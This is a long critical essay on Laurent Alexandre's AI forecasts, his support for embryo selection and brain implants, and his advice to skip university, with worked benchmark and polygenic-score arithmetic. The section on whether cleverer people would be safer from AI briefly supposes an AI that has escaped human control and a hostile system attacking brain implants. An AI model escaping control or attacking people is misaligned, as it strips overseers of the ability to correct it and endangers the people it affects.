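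The claim about a thousandth has a similar problem. IQ points aren't amounts like kilograms, so a person who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one who scores 70. If we take the numbers literally anyway, the average human would be a thousandth as intelligent as a machine with an IQ of 100,000. At 81 points a year, a machine would need more than 1,200 years to reach that score, not ten.

The two figures are also hard to reconcile with the one from 2017. If humans and machines started level, a machine that doubled every year would be about a thousand times ahead after ten years. At a hundredfold a year, it would reach that lead in eighteen months. Alexandre therefore forecast far slower growth in 2025 than in 2017, unless he was measuring different things. He didn't say what he was measuring either time.

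The podcast notes attribute the 4.5-day figure only to unnamed "analyses of exponential technological progress". It may come from published test results. In May 2024 no AI scored above 90 on an IQ test whose questions its makers had kept offline, according to TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ*. The first version of o1 appeared that September, and the testers put its IQ between 100 and 120. At 120, AI had gained 30 points in about four months, or one every four days. At 100, it had gained one every twelve days. This is only a guess about his source, but it shows how easily a single jump between models can produce a very high rate.

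Scores did not keep rising at that rate. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 136 on an online quiz from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the high-IQ society, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 150 on the same quiz, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. The gain was 14 points in nearly eleven months, compared with the 72 points that Alexandre's rate would have given.

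A much less dramatic forecast from the same kind of data was more accurate. After testing o1 in 2024, Maxim Lott predicted that AIs would start to score above 140 in 2026, which implied a gain of at least 20 points in two years. The Deep Dive called this "a huge projection", but if anything it was slightly cautious.

Even accurate scores wouldn't give a machine an IQ in the human sense. On the Mensa quiz, the text-only version of o1 Pro scored 122 and the version that could read images scored 86. Psychologists would not know how to interpret a person's score if it fell 36 points because the puzzles were presented in a different format.

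The offline test raises another doubt, because o3 scored 116 on it, twenty points lower than on the public quiz. One likely reason is that its training data included the public puzzles or discussions of them. The testers wrote the offline questions to rule this out, and meant them to be equally difficult. A score of 116 puts o3 in about the top 15% of people, while 136 would put it in the top 1%.

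In The Human Intelligence Podcast's *AI vs Human Intelligence*, Gilles Gignac, an intelligence researcher at the University of Western Australia, distinguishes intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from achievement. A student who has memorised last year's exam can get full marks on it, which is an achievement, but we learn little from those marks about how the student would do on a new exam. Similarly, high test scores leave it unclear how well a system trained on a large part of the internet would solve new problems.

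IQ scores are useful for people mainly because human abilities are correlated. Someone who does very well on pattern puzzles is likely to do fairly well at mathematics and at learning a new job, so a short test predicts many abilities it doesn't measure. We can't assume this about a machine. It may solve the puzzles as well as the top 1% of people and still fail at something a child finds easy, so its score wouldn't reliably tell an employer how well it would do a job.

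### Empathy, managers and electricity

Alexandre can also overstate real results when he makes claims about the present. Neysen examined three of these claims after the Wavre lecture.

Alexandre explained the chatbot's higher empathy ratings in the Californian study by saying that a hungry doctor pays less attention, while an AI never gets hungry or tired. Neysen instead pointed to the length of the answers, since patients may take a long reply as a sign that somebody has spent time on them. He added that, according to other research, patients judge a doctor's empathy largely from body language, especially eye contact, which a written exchange leaves out. The study is decent evidence that a chatbot can write a kinder message than a busy doctor, but not that a frightened patient would prefer a chatbot to a doctor in the room.

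Alexandre also said that the head of IT would take over the job of the head of human resources. He expected artificial brains to surpass human ones soon, so that AI would make a company's strategic decisions and supervise the work, and human management would become obsolete. Neysen predicted the opposite. He argued that AI would make computer systems more autonomous and resilient, while employees in an increasingly technological workplace would need human managers more than ever. He also dismissed any comparison between the brain and AI as nonsense, which goes too far, because one can compare how well they do a particular job without assuming that they work alike. Neither man offered data on what companies were doing. But Neysen had noticed a weakness in Alexandre's prediction, since an AI that could run a company could presumably run its computers too, which would leave the head of IT no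 safer than the head of human resources.

The third claim was that heavy use of AI would make the world greener than ever, because an AI does a given task with less harm to the environment. Neysen accepted that this could be true of some individual tasks, but objected that it left out the effects of training and the growth in use. He cited a University of Washington professor's estimate that training the model behind an early version of ChatGPT took about 10 gigawatt-hours, as much electricity as more than 1,000 households use in a year. Answering users' questions took another gigawatt-hour a day.

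On those figures, use overtakes training in ten days and comes to more than 36 times as much over a year. Training therefore matters less than Neysen implied, which makes his point about volume more important. If an AI drafts a letter with half the electricity a person would have used but people ask for ten times as many letters, consumption goes up fivefold. Alexandre could therefore be right about the electricity saved on each letter but wrong about AI's overall effect on the environment.

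He made a similar leap on *Légende* in 2026, when he said that ChatGPT was already four times better than a doctor at diagnosis. If a doctor gets more than a quarter of diagnoses right, nothing can be right four times as often. The claim could make sense for unusually difficult cases, or if it meant that the AI made a quarter as many mistakes, but viewers could not tell which he meant.

### What better yardsticks show

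Researchers have built better measures of progress than IQ. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5. The scores look like IQs but aren't scaled to the human population, so it's a coincidence that GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 159 on the index is close to its 150 on the Mensa quiz.

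Between March 2023 and June 2024, the best score on the index rose by less than four points, from 126 to 130. But between September 2024 and June 2026 it rose by nearly 26, from 137 to 162. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't use step-by-step reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

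METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model can complete on half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It also estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the horizons for recent models by up to a fifth. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the newest models are hard to measure.

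A doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 17 in a year, well short of Alexandre's hundredfold, which would require a doubling every 55 days. At his rate, the horizon would have grown from one hour to almost 32 hours in the nine months between those two models, instead of to a little over five hours. He never applied his figure to time horizons, and a longer horizon isn't the same thing as higher productivity, but the comparison is still useful because the time horizon is one of the fastest-growing measures anyone has published.

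The two measures can't be checked against each other point by point, because a time horizon of ten hours is twice one of five hours, but a score of 160 on Epoch's index isn't any particular multiple of 80. Neither measure defines a threshold for human intelligence. Both show that AI systems have improved quickly since 2024, and Alexandre was right about that. Someone who accepted Ezratty's arithmetic in 2017 and concluded that nothing dramatic was coming would have been worse prepared for 2026 than someone who believed Alexandre's general message and ignored his numbers.

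He can't take too much credit for the direction, though, because many people predicted that AI would improve fast. A forecaster earns trust by saying how fast. His most restrained forecast, that AI would not approach the brain's versatility before 2030, now looks too slow, while the rates of improvement he predicted were much too high. He has also brought the date forward as the systems improved, from some time after 2030 to within two thousand days and then to 2027. It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but it means he was partly following events rather than foreseeing them.

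The forecast for 2027 is the one readers will soon be able to check, but the result depends heavily on whether AI must beat "all" humans or "nearly all". An AI must beat the world's best radiologist to beat all humans at reading scans, but it could beat nearly all humans while losing to every radiologist, since few people are radiologists. An AI that met the stronger standard across nearly all intellectual work would be superhuman. AI already meets the weaker standard on many written tasks. In the interview, Alexandre pointed to mathematics, where researchers who had thought AI would never solve high-level problems were finding that it could outdo them. He also said that invented facts were disappearing from AI's answers. He didn't say which other tasks should count or who would judge them.

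## Enhancing human brains as the answer to AI

Alexandre believes that people must become more intelligent to stay useful beside cheap AI, through embryo selection and brain implants. In embryo selection, a couple produces several embryos through IVF, a laboratory reads the DNA of each, and the couple chooses the one with the highest genetically predicted intelligence. A brain implant is a set of electrodes that a surgeon places in a person's brain and connects to a computer. In his 2023 article for Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Alexandre calls the two methods complementary. Selection, or genetic modification, would act before birth, and schools would keep adjusting people's brains throughout their lives, because the abilities people need will keep changing as AI does.

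In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le médecin de demain doit devenir le patron d'une PME high-tech* (2018), an interviewer suggested that implants might be simpler than embryo selection. Alexandre disagreed because doctors already select. They have screened for Down's syndrome for decades, which he calls negative eugenics. He expects society to accept positive eugenics, choosing the "best" embryo, even more easily.

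### Does he want it to happen?

His earliest statements are predictions. In 2014 he declared that "we have entered the age of eugenics", according to Gènéthique's *Joint interview with Jacques Testart and Jean-Marie Le Méné*. Gènéthique's *Could human intelligence be genetically modified before long* reports that he also thought anxiety about AI would persuade most parents to accept enhancement. He repeated this after his 2023 book, in the undated interview with Revue Politique et Parlementaire, where he says that AI will marginalise a large part of the population and that this will make parents accept implants and embryo selection.

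His own feelings are less clear. In the 2018 interview he called himself "very torn", though "rather a bioprogressive", and said both transhumanists and bioconservatives held legitimate views.

Alexandre is much less torn in the 2023 article. He writes that France should break "neurogenetic determinism" by 2050 and that a right to a high IQ will come to seem as obvious as equality between men and women. He says that people who refuse brain enhancement out of humanist feeling are leading the country into a revolutionary situation. He also seems to have advocated a cruder policy that needs no new technology. Mines Paris' *Revues scientifiques*, a reading list on the controversy over intelligence, includes a column he wrote for *L'Express* headlined "Let's encourage gifted women to have more children".

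Alexandre advocates enhancement, but conditionally. He argues that the Chinese and the Americans will raise their children's IQs, that French children will fall behind if France refuses to do the same, and that the state should therefore offer enhancement to everybody. Someone can accept this reasoning and still dislike its conclusion, which is probably why he seems to be predicting enhancement in some interviews and campaigning for it in others.

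American support for embryo selection is weaker than Alexandre suggests. He told *Revue Politique et Parlementaire* that Americans overwhelmingly favoured it, but the figure he gave was 38%, a minority. It seems to come from a 2023 survey in *Science*, which asked Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and that the test was free. Most couples would have to start IVF to select an embryo, which would presumably make many of them think harder about it.

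He also says cost won't be a problem, because the price of electronics keeps falling and implants will get cheaper as mobile phones did. That may be true of the chip, but it isn't true of the brain surgery needed to implant it, or of the hormone injections, egg collection and laboratory work that IVF requires.

### What "more than half" means

*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences. De Vienne explains in *L'héritabilité, un concept utile souvent dévoyé* that it runs from 0, when the environment accounts for all the variation, to 1, when genetic differences do. It is easy to confuse with heredity, which concerns how genes produce a trait in an individual. For example, genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, but adults who have fewer have usually lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is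 low.

A heritability of 50% for IQ means that about half of the variation in scores is associated with genetic variation. De Vienne warns against misreading it to mean that half of a person's intelligence comes from DNA.

Alexandre writes that 64% of our *differences* in reading ability are genetic in origin, which is the correct way to state heritability. Within a few lines of the same article, he also makes the mistake of writing that DNA determines more than 50% of our intelligence, and he concludes that school and family culture don't weigh much. But if a country gave every child an equally good teacher, teaching would no longer cause any differences in reading, so the heritability of reading would go up. That wouldn't mean the teachers were useless, because heritability can be high simply when schools treat children alike.

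The number itself is credible. Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the variants that differ between people. For IQ, such studies tend to find roughly 50%, with less in young children and more in adults. Alexandre relies on the psychologist Robert Plomin, whose 2018 book *Blueprint* argues for the importance of genes. ScienceBlog's *Lies, damned lies, and GWAS* (2018) attacks the book's message that "DNA makes you who you are". It accepts that genes influence complex behaviour but objects that we have almost no idea how.

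Heritability is also a poor guide to which remedy will work. Short sight is highly heritable, yet glasses correct it. Alexandre partly agrees in some interviews. He told Bloëdt (2018), in *La gestion des inégalités intellectuelles*, that no technology could yet raise people's cognitive abilities, and that he wanted research in teaching methods that would one day "dynamite" genetic determinism. He compared this with breast cancer research, on which he thought the world had spent about 100 billion dollars since 1960. That would be a good argument for spending more on education research, which involves neither embryos nor brain implants.

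### The best of ten embryos

To choose an embryo, doctors need a *polygenic score* rather than a heritability figure. The score is a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers build one by comparing the genomes of a very large number of people, finding variants that are slightly more common among those with high test scores, and giving each variant a weight. In *Les scores polygéniques pangénomiques comme nouvelle forme de mesure de l'humain*, Dheur and Saupe describe the traits involved as depending on hundreds of genes. A 2017 study of 78,000 people, reported by the Quebec science news site Pieuvre, linked 52 genes to intelligence. The resulting score explained at most about 5% of the variance in test results, far below 50%.

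The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is

gain in IQ points = 15 × *E* × *r* / √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. *E* is how many standard deviations above average we should expect the highest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution to be, which is about 1.54 for ten draws. The correlation between the score and IQ, *r*, is the square root of the share of variance explained, so a score that explains 5% has an *r* of about 0.22. We divide by √2 because embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variance of the general population.

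With ten embryos and a 5% score, the gain is 15 × 1.54 × 0.22 / 1.41, or about 3.6 points. Other assumptions give the following results:

| Variance the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten takes ten times the work and yields about 1.6 times the gain. A better score helps more, but the gain grows only with the square root of the variance the score explains, so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much variance.

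The bottom row matches the figures in Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2014 paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, which estimated a gain of 11.5 points from the best of ten and 18.8 from the best of a hundred. These estimates assume that geneticists had learned to predict nearly all the inherited variation, which they were nowhere near doing. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the scores that existed in 2019 and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. They also studied large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height wasn't the tallest.

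Newer figures fall between the two. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was telling customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. By the formula, that requires a score that explains about 14% of the variance. The claim isn't absurd, but the company had a commercial interest in making it. A couple choosing among its own embryos is also comparing siblings, and scores for intelligence tend to work less well between siblings than between strangers, partly because parents provide a home environment as well as genes.

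Ordinary differences between siblings can easily outweigh an advantage of a few points. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child with an expected advantage of 3.6 points would outscore a randomly chosen sibling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% without selection.

Parents may mistake an embryo's percentile on a polygenic score for the child's expected percentile in IQ. *The "Smarter" Babies of Silicon Valley* describes Simone and Malcolm Collins, American campaigners for higher birth rates, who chose an embryo whose polygenic score put it in the 99th percentile for the likelihood of exceptionally high intelligence. A person in the 99th percentile for IQ scores about 135. But if the polygenic score explains 10% of the variance in IQ and we know nothing else about the family, a child with that score has an expected IQ of about 111.

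In the 2023 article, Alexandre uses the French policy of halving class sizes for the first year of primary school in poor areas as evidence against schools. Pupils gained 0.08 of a standard deviation in French and 0.13 in mathematics, an effect he calls real but "very weak". Choosing the best of ten embryos, using a score that explains 5% of the variance in IQ, would raise IQ by 0.24 of a standard deviation. School tests aren't IQ tests, and early gains at school often fade, but it is odd to call the first effect very weak and then base the welfare state of 2050 on one that is two or three times as large.

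### A child selected in 2026

A child whose parents select an embryo in 2026 will be born in 2026 or 2027 and turn 18 in the mid-2040s. If the child becomes a researcher, their first useful work will probably come around 2050. Alexandre expects AI to overtake nearly all humans in 2027, when the child will still be a baby.

In 2023 he put GPT-4's verbal IQ at 155 and wrote that ChatGPT was gaining three points a month. IQ is a poor measure of machines, but by his figures, AI would gain as many points in five weeks as choosing the best of ten embryos would add, and it would keep improving as the child grew up.

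Selection would also spread slowly. Assisted reproduction accounts for roughly one French birth in thirty. If every couple using it chose the best of ten embryos with a genetic score that explains 5% of the variation in IQ, the average IQ of that year's babies would rise by about an eighth of a point. For a larger rise, millions of couples who can conceive without help would have to go through IVF.

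If biologists learned to make eggs from stem cells, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. Laboratories might even compress several generations of selection by making new eggs and sperm from the best embryos and repeating the process. Shulman and Bostrom thought that several rounds could produce very large gains in intelligence. According to *Eugénistes et fiers de l'être* (2023), Sam Altman finances Conception, a company that is trying to make human eggs from stem cells, and was among the first investors in Genomic Prediction, which sells polygenic tests of embryos for disease risk. But even if the technique worked tomorrow, the children would need the usual time to grow up.

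### What implants can do

Implants work on adults, so the timing objection doesn't apply to them. So far, they have restored some of the abilities that disabled people had lost. A team at the University of California, Davis, published one of the best results in 2024. Its patient had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, and very few people could still understand his speech. As he tried to speak, 256 electrodes recorded his brain activity and a computer turned it into words, with 97.5% accuracy and at about 32 words a minute. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. By early 2026, about twenty paralysed people had one, which they use to move a cursor, type and play games.

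These achievements are remarkable, but they would be almost useless to a healthy person. People speak at around 150 words a minute in ordinary conversation, so a healthy person can ask an AI a question aloud several times faster than the Californian patient could through his implant, and without brain surgery.

The nearest thing to enhancement is an American experiment from 2018. Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential to memory. They recorded the pattern of activity that accompanied successful remembering and played it back while the patients did memory tests. Scores improved by around 35%. But the patients had impaired memories, the tests were simple, and remembering pictures better is very different from having a higher IQ. In 2026, Alexandre's statement to Bloëdt that no technology raises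 cognitive ability was still true of implants in healthy adults.

That could change. An opinion piece in CNRS Le Journal that is very hostile to transhumanism says people shouldn't reject brain implants or gene therapy on principle, but should watch how society uses them. To raise intelligence, an implant would have to help people understand and judge the AI's answers. Faster access to the AI wouldn't speed up their thinking, which is the slow part.

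### Would cleverer people be safer from AI?

Alexandre's case for enhancement is mostly about jobs and inequality. The Silicon Valley article reports that some supporters of embryo selection go further, believing that selected children will one day save the world from the dangers of AI.

This idea has a serious version. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that people must work out how to control a very capable machine by foresight, because they may not get a second attempt, and that greater intelligence helps more with such problems than with those that can be solved by trial and error. A generation with more outstanding mathematicians might work out how to give a machine safe goals. Even a small rise in average intelligence could matter, because it would produce a proportionally larger increase in the number of people at the very top. If everyone gained 3.6 IQ points, the share of people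 above 145 would roughly double.

But the same people could build more dangerous machines faster, and the companies building them can at present pay very well. Enhancement makes us safer only if it speeds up work on controlling AI more than work on making it more capable. It also has to arrive in time, and the selected children would start work around 2050.

Enhancement looks even worse as a way of keeping pace with machines. Making people five or even twenty IQ points smarter would do little to help them against a machine that had escaped control. Brain implants might make things worse, because a hostile system could attack them. Alexandre sees the difficulty when someone else proposes the remedy. In the interview with Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he calls it strange that Musk wants to fight all-powerful AIs by creating an even more intelligent one.

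His remedy is slow, so it would have a better chance if governments slowed AI down for thirty years. But he says in the same interview that he doesn't think anyone can, and he suspects that many who call for a pause only want time to catch up.

### What the geneticists objected to

In April 2018 the geneticist Axel Kahn and about twenty other researchers published an opinion piece in *Le Monde* against what they called genetic "fake news". The profile of Alexandre in Le Quotidien du Médecin presents the piece as an attack on his claims about the heritability of intelligence and quotes the word "propagandist". Biopolitical Times' *French scientists call for stop to “fake news” about genetics and intelligence* describes a protest against pseudoscientific claims that link genes and intelligence to class, ethnicity and gender, and doesn't mention Alexandre. The passage it translates accuses unnamed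 "scientists claiming to represent the current state of knowledge" of a breach of ethics. That description suits a researcher better than a surgeon turned essayist, so Alexandre was probably one target among several.

The signatories' main scientific claim was that, apart from certain harmful genetic anomalies, nobody had identified genetic variants that undoubtedly lead, through a purely biological chain of causes, to differences in the brain and then in thinking or behaviour. This is compatible with a heritability of 50%, because twin studies can estimate how much of the variation is associated with genes without identifying any particular gene.

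The claim weakens the case for genetic modification much more than the case for embryo selection. A score can help a couple choose an embryo even if nobody knows how the variants work, provided that it predicts differences between siblings. But editing a variant that accompanies high scores without causing them will achieve nothing and may do harm. Alexandre often conflates the two techniques. In the 2018 interview he moved within a few sentences from testing embryos to raising children's IQ by gene therapy.

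Kahn was blunt about genetic modification. His interview in Le Quotidien du Médecin was headlined *Améliorer génétiquement des bébés est insensé* ("Genetically improving babies is senseless"). He was discussing the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Kahn thought that the first person to do this might go to prison but would leave his name in history, and that this was an incredibly strong motive. His remark gave Alexandre some unintended support, because it is a good reason to doubt that bans will stop everyone.

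### The charge of eugenics

Jacques Testart, the IVF pioneer who debated Alexandre in 2018, has made the charge of eugenics most persistently. He fears a eugenics that is "soft, consensual and democratic", a phrase of his that the chair recalled when he appeared before a bioethics inquiry at the Assemblée nationale. Parents would select embryos with doctors' help, and the state wouldn't sterilise anybody. In Gènéthique's *For Jacques Testart, transhumanism is a new form of eugenics*, he says that a right to a child is turning into a right to a child of a certain quality. He counts Alexandre among the "moderate" transhumanists, unlike the extremists who want to merge people with machines, although Alexandre recommends brain implants.

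Alexandre says "Yes, transhumanists are eugenists" in Gènéthique's *Transhumanism*, which reports his debate with Jean-Marie Le Méné, the head of the anti-abortion Lejeune Foundation. Gènéthique counts Le Méné and Testart among its experts, so it had a motive to publish the quote, but Alexandre also predicts "intellectual eugenics", unprompted, in Le Quotidien du Médecin. He defends this by arguing that society already practises eugenics and that other countries will go further.

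The first part of this defence is inconclusive, because screening for Down's syndrome looks for a specific condition that a test can detect reliably, while selection for IQ ranks healthy embryos by a weak prediction. Alliance VITA's *Embryo selection according to its future IQ*, from another group opposed to abortion, adds that selection doesn't raise anybody's IQ. This is correct, because without selection the chosen child wouldn't have been less clever; a different child would have been born. Selection might change a population, but it can't benefit a particular child as a vaccine or a good teacher can.

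Alexandre has taken two positions on international regulation of enhancement. In the debate with Le Méné he called for it, so that people couldn't travel to wherever enhancement was legal. In Le Quotidien du Médecin he called it "totally illusory" and joked that French bioethics laws worked only for people who couldn't take a plane. French law forbids eugenic practices that aim to organise the selection of persons, and Attac, the anti-globalisation association, fears that clinics will introduce what the law prohibits by sorting IVF embryos. The national ethics committee (CCNE) took up the question in *Avis 138*, partly because the word "eugenics" had returned to public debate. *Avis 138* recalls an earlier call for an international moratorium on heritable changes to the genome. It says that removing the technical uncertainties would still leave the ethical question of where care for an individual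 ends and the transformation of the species begins.

Alexandre's strongest reply is about class. In 2018 he asked whether the elites had the right to stop the Yellow Vests, the protesters then occupying French roundabouts, from raising their children's IQs so that the children could get into Harvard. It's a good question for anyone who would ban enhancement while paying for private tuition. But he also says that competition from AI will make enhancement parents' only hope of securing their children's future. In that case parents wouldn't be very free to refuse it, which is close to what Testart fears. *Trois jours chez les transhumanistes*, a hostile account by the technology-critical Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre, credits Alexandre with not denying that "progress" constrains people.

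### Gods and useless people

In 2019 Alexandre spoke to students from some of France's most selective science schools and borrowed Yuval Noah Harari's vision of a future divided between "gods" and "useless" people. He placed the students with the gods and the Yellow Vests with the useless. The remark became notorious, and many people took it as plain contempt.

His written statements are less contemptuous. In the 2023 article he calls Harari's wording atrocious and the vision behind it a political nightmare, and says that everything must be done to stop an aristocracy of intelligence from manipulating the "useless". According to Picard's review, he ends the 2017 book with the same idea, that the industrialisation of AI must go together with a "democratisation of biological intelligence". He doesn't want the division, but he thinks it's coming and that differences in ability explain it. A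 student flattered as a future god could easily have remembered only that part.

The explanation fits the Yellow Vests badly. Alexandre said in 2018 that people became Yellow Vests when they found the world of AI and the new economy harder than others did. But the movement began over a fuel tax, when AI had replaced very few French workers, and many of the protesters had jobs. They complained about the cost of driving to work, which intelligent people can also struggle to afford.

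Democratising intelligence by embryo selection would also face a practical obstacle that he doesn't discuss. Researchers have built polygenic scores mostly from the DNA of people of European descent, and the scores predict less well for everyone else. A free national programme would therefore give many French families with African or Asian ancestry a smaller benefit, adding to any disadvantages they already had.

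### The organised transhumanists

France's transhumanist association is the Association française transhumaniste, or Technoprog. IRCAM's *Marc Roux* describes it as "progressist" and its president, Roux, as a historian by training who wrote a book on transhumanism in the service of social progress. In his lecture in the parish series at Auteuil, Roux (2023) complains that French critics came to know transhumanism through its radical early forms, even though the international movement had been growing more moderate and progressive since the late 1990s.

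Technoprog defines itself by its social aims, without reference to Alexandre. Live Forever Club's *AFT* reproduces its statement of purpose, which puts the radical extension of healthy life first and also calls for protection of the environment and attention to health risks, "all in the interest of social justice". Alexandre could agree with the aim of longer life and perhaps with that of justice, since he too wants enhancement for everybody. The environmental aim would be harder for him to accept, since the same 2023 article in which he demands a right to a high IQ also says schools should stop being the mouthpiece of "apocalyptic ayatollahs" and Greta Thunberg.

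Technoprog and Alexandre also start from different problems. Technoprog treats a longer and healthier life as worth having even if nobody builds a superhuman machine. Alexandre's case for enhancing the brain would lose most of its urgency without the prospect of such a machine.

### Living 1,000 years

In 2017, Alexandre was asking how children could compete with AI. By 2026, in the subtitle of *Vivre 1.000 ans*, he and his co-author Tsicopoulos were asking whether a world in which AI reigns and death retreats is a dream or a nightmare.

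The two men's interview with Lui (2026) is about love, family and robots. Tsicopoulos doubts that love can last a thousand years and expects the nuclear family to break up into a multitude of families. He worries that a generation will become attached to ChatGPT, which is always kind and always answers. Alexandre thinks that humanoid robots with warm synthetic skin will make this easier. He is more conservative about the family, which he expects to hold up better than other institutions and to help people bear constant technological change. He also predicts that young people will revolt against AI and that social and psychological troubles will follow.

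Neither embryo selection nor implants come up in the conversation. Perhaps they didn't suit a men's magazine, and he may well still believe in both. But the emphasis has moved from beating the machines to living beside them, a problem today's adults can at least do something about.

Longer lives would also make embryo selection an even slower remedy, because selection changes a population only as new people replace old ones. If medicine extended lives to a thousand years, someone born in 2000 with unselected genes could still be competing with AI in 2900.

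## His advice to skip university, and the evidence on jobs

Alexandre's advice to young adults is mostly about education, since embryo selection can't help people who are already born. In October 2025 he published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"), with the milder subtitle "Learning differently in the age of AI". He wrote it with the essayist Olivier Babeau, who heads the think tank Institut Sapiens and teaches at the University of Bordeaux.

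### From obsolete schools to obsolete degrees

In his 2017 book, Alexandre called school an obsolete technology. According to Picard, his reason was that intelligence is mostly settled before birth. In his 2023 article for Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he called school as archaic as the medicine of 1750 and added that it pushes children towards the jobs AI threatens most. He still expected schools of some kind to exist in 2050, but with neuroscientists in place of teachers. He wrote that today's teachers never assess a pupil's brain before teaching, much as surgeons in 1860 never washed their hands before operating.

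The 2025 book focuses more on speed. *Ne faites plus d'études*, a review in Conflits that quotes the book at length, reports its central claim that schooling is finished as a separate stage of life and that people will have to keep learning on their own initiative. Alexandre and Babeau write that countries measure progress in years of study, while AI learns in milliseconds.

The old reason and the new one are hard to reconcile. If genes matter so much that good teaching makes little difference, teaching yourself with a chatbot shouldn't make much difference either. The book avoids this problem by counting willpower as well as ability. It predicts a "pitiless economic Darwinism" in which the economy leaves behind people whose brains are too slow and people who have no urge to learn.

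### What the book recommends, and to whom

Alexandre and Babeau argue that a degree used to bring in a kind of rent, because employers paid for knowledge that other people didn't have. Now anyone can get the same knowledge from an AI, and a person who uses AI well is worth more than one with an encyclopaedic memory. They also say that knowledge goes out of date faster, so what a student learns over five years may no longer be true or useful by the end, and that there are too many degrees for any one to impress an employer. People were making this last complaint long before ChatGPT.

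Alexandre recommends replacing long courses with self-teaching, very short courses and skill in directing several AIs at once. He told the Belgian site 21News that he would start a company immediately if he were eighteen.

The claim that knowledge goes out of date is true of some subjects but not others. A student who learned a particular programming tool in 2021 may never use it again, but most of the mathematics behind neural networks was developed decades earlier. In medicine, guidelines change every few years, while anatomy hardly changes. So the argument gives students a good reason to avoid courses that teach mainly current tools, but a much weaker reason to avoid university.

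It is also unclear who should follow the advice. In the same interview, Alexandre complains that universities admitted young people who weren't clever enough or weren't brave enough to work hard. But these are the people least likely to teach themselves anything difficult. Brilliant and driven people might manage it, though they would probably do well at university too.

The book expects an immense need for "ultra-qualified" people to coordinate and police human and artificial intelligences, which is odd given its title. It doesn't predict that work will disappear, "at least not right away".

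Babeau is more moderate in person. According to Video Highlight's *L'IA rend la prépa et les écoles inutiles ?*, a machine-made summary of a filmed debate, he explains that the book favours lifelong learning. He also praises his own years in a *classe préparatoire*, or *prépa*, the intensive course that prepares students for the entrance exams of France's selective *grandes écoles*. Someone in the debate suggests reading the book's title as an invitation to attend a prépa, which would normally mean five years of study, two in the prépa and three at a grande école. *Étudier à l'étranger*, an article on Expat.com, attributes a different position to the two men, that studying is pointless at a university that leaves AI out of its courses. That is advice about choosing a university, and many academics would agree with some of it.

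Alexandre has also taken a moderate position on schools. In November 2026, while secondary-school pupils were protesting, he declined to set school against AI. He called AI the best teacher in the world, provided that more is demanded of pupils, according to Atlantico's *Panne d'avenir ?* (2026). He did not withdraw his claims about universities in that remark.

The riskiest part of his advice is not to study medicine. *Étudier à l'étranger* points out that nobody can become a doctor, lawyer, architect or judge without long study. Someone who skipped medical school and learned all of medicine from a chatbot would still not be allowed to treat patients. Alexandre himself forecasts that the law will stop doctors from prescribing without an AI's approval, but a qualified doctor would still do the prescribing.

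### Can the untaught judge an AI's answers?

On the radio station Europe 1 in October 2025, Alexandre said that ChatGPT was the best teacher he had ever had. *(Dés)apprendre avec l’intelligence artificielle générative ?*, an essay on the website of a Swiss upper-secondary school, argues that he can say so only because other teachers taught him first. His education lets him compare the chatbot's answers with what he knows, choose among them and notice mistakes. Pupils who learned everything from the chatbot would have nothing to compare its answers with.

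This is the best objection to the book. Alexandre trained as a urologist, so he would have a good chance of noticing if a chatbot recommended the wrong treatment for a kidney infection. A beginner would probably find the answer convincing. But the objection doesn't show how much teaching a person needs first. Beginners can also look things up in a textbook, and they can check some answers without much knowledge, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

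The essay supports its case with a 2025 experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 54 adults to write essays over four months, some with ChatGPT, some with a search engine and some with no help, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. ChatGPT made the work faster. But 83% of those who used it couldn't accurately recall what they had written minutes earlier, compared with about 10% of those who worked unaided. In the last session, the researchers took ChatGPT away from people who had been using it, and their brain activity stayed low. The researchers also gave ChatGPT to people who had been working unaided, and their activity rose sharply.

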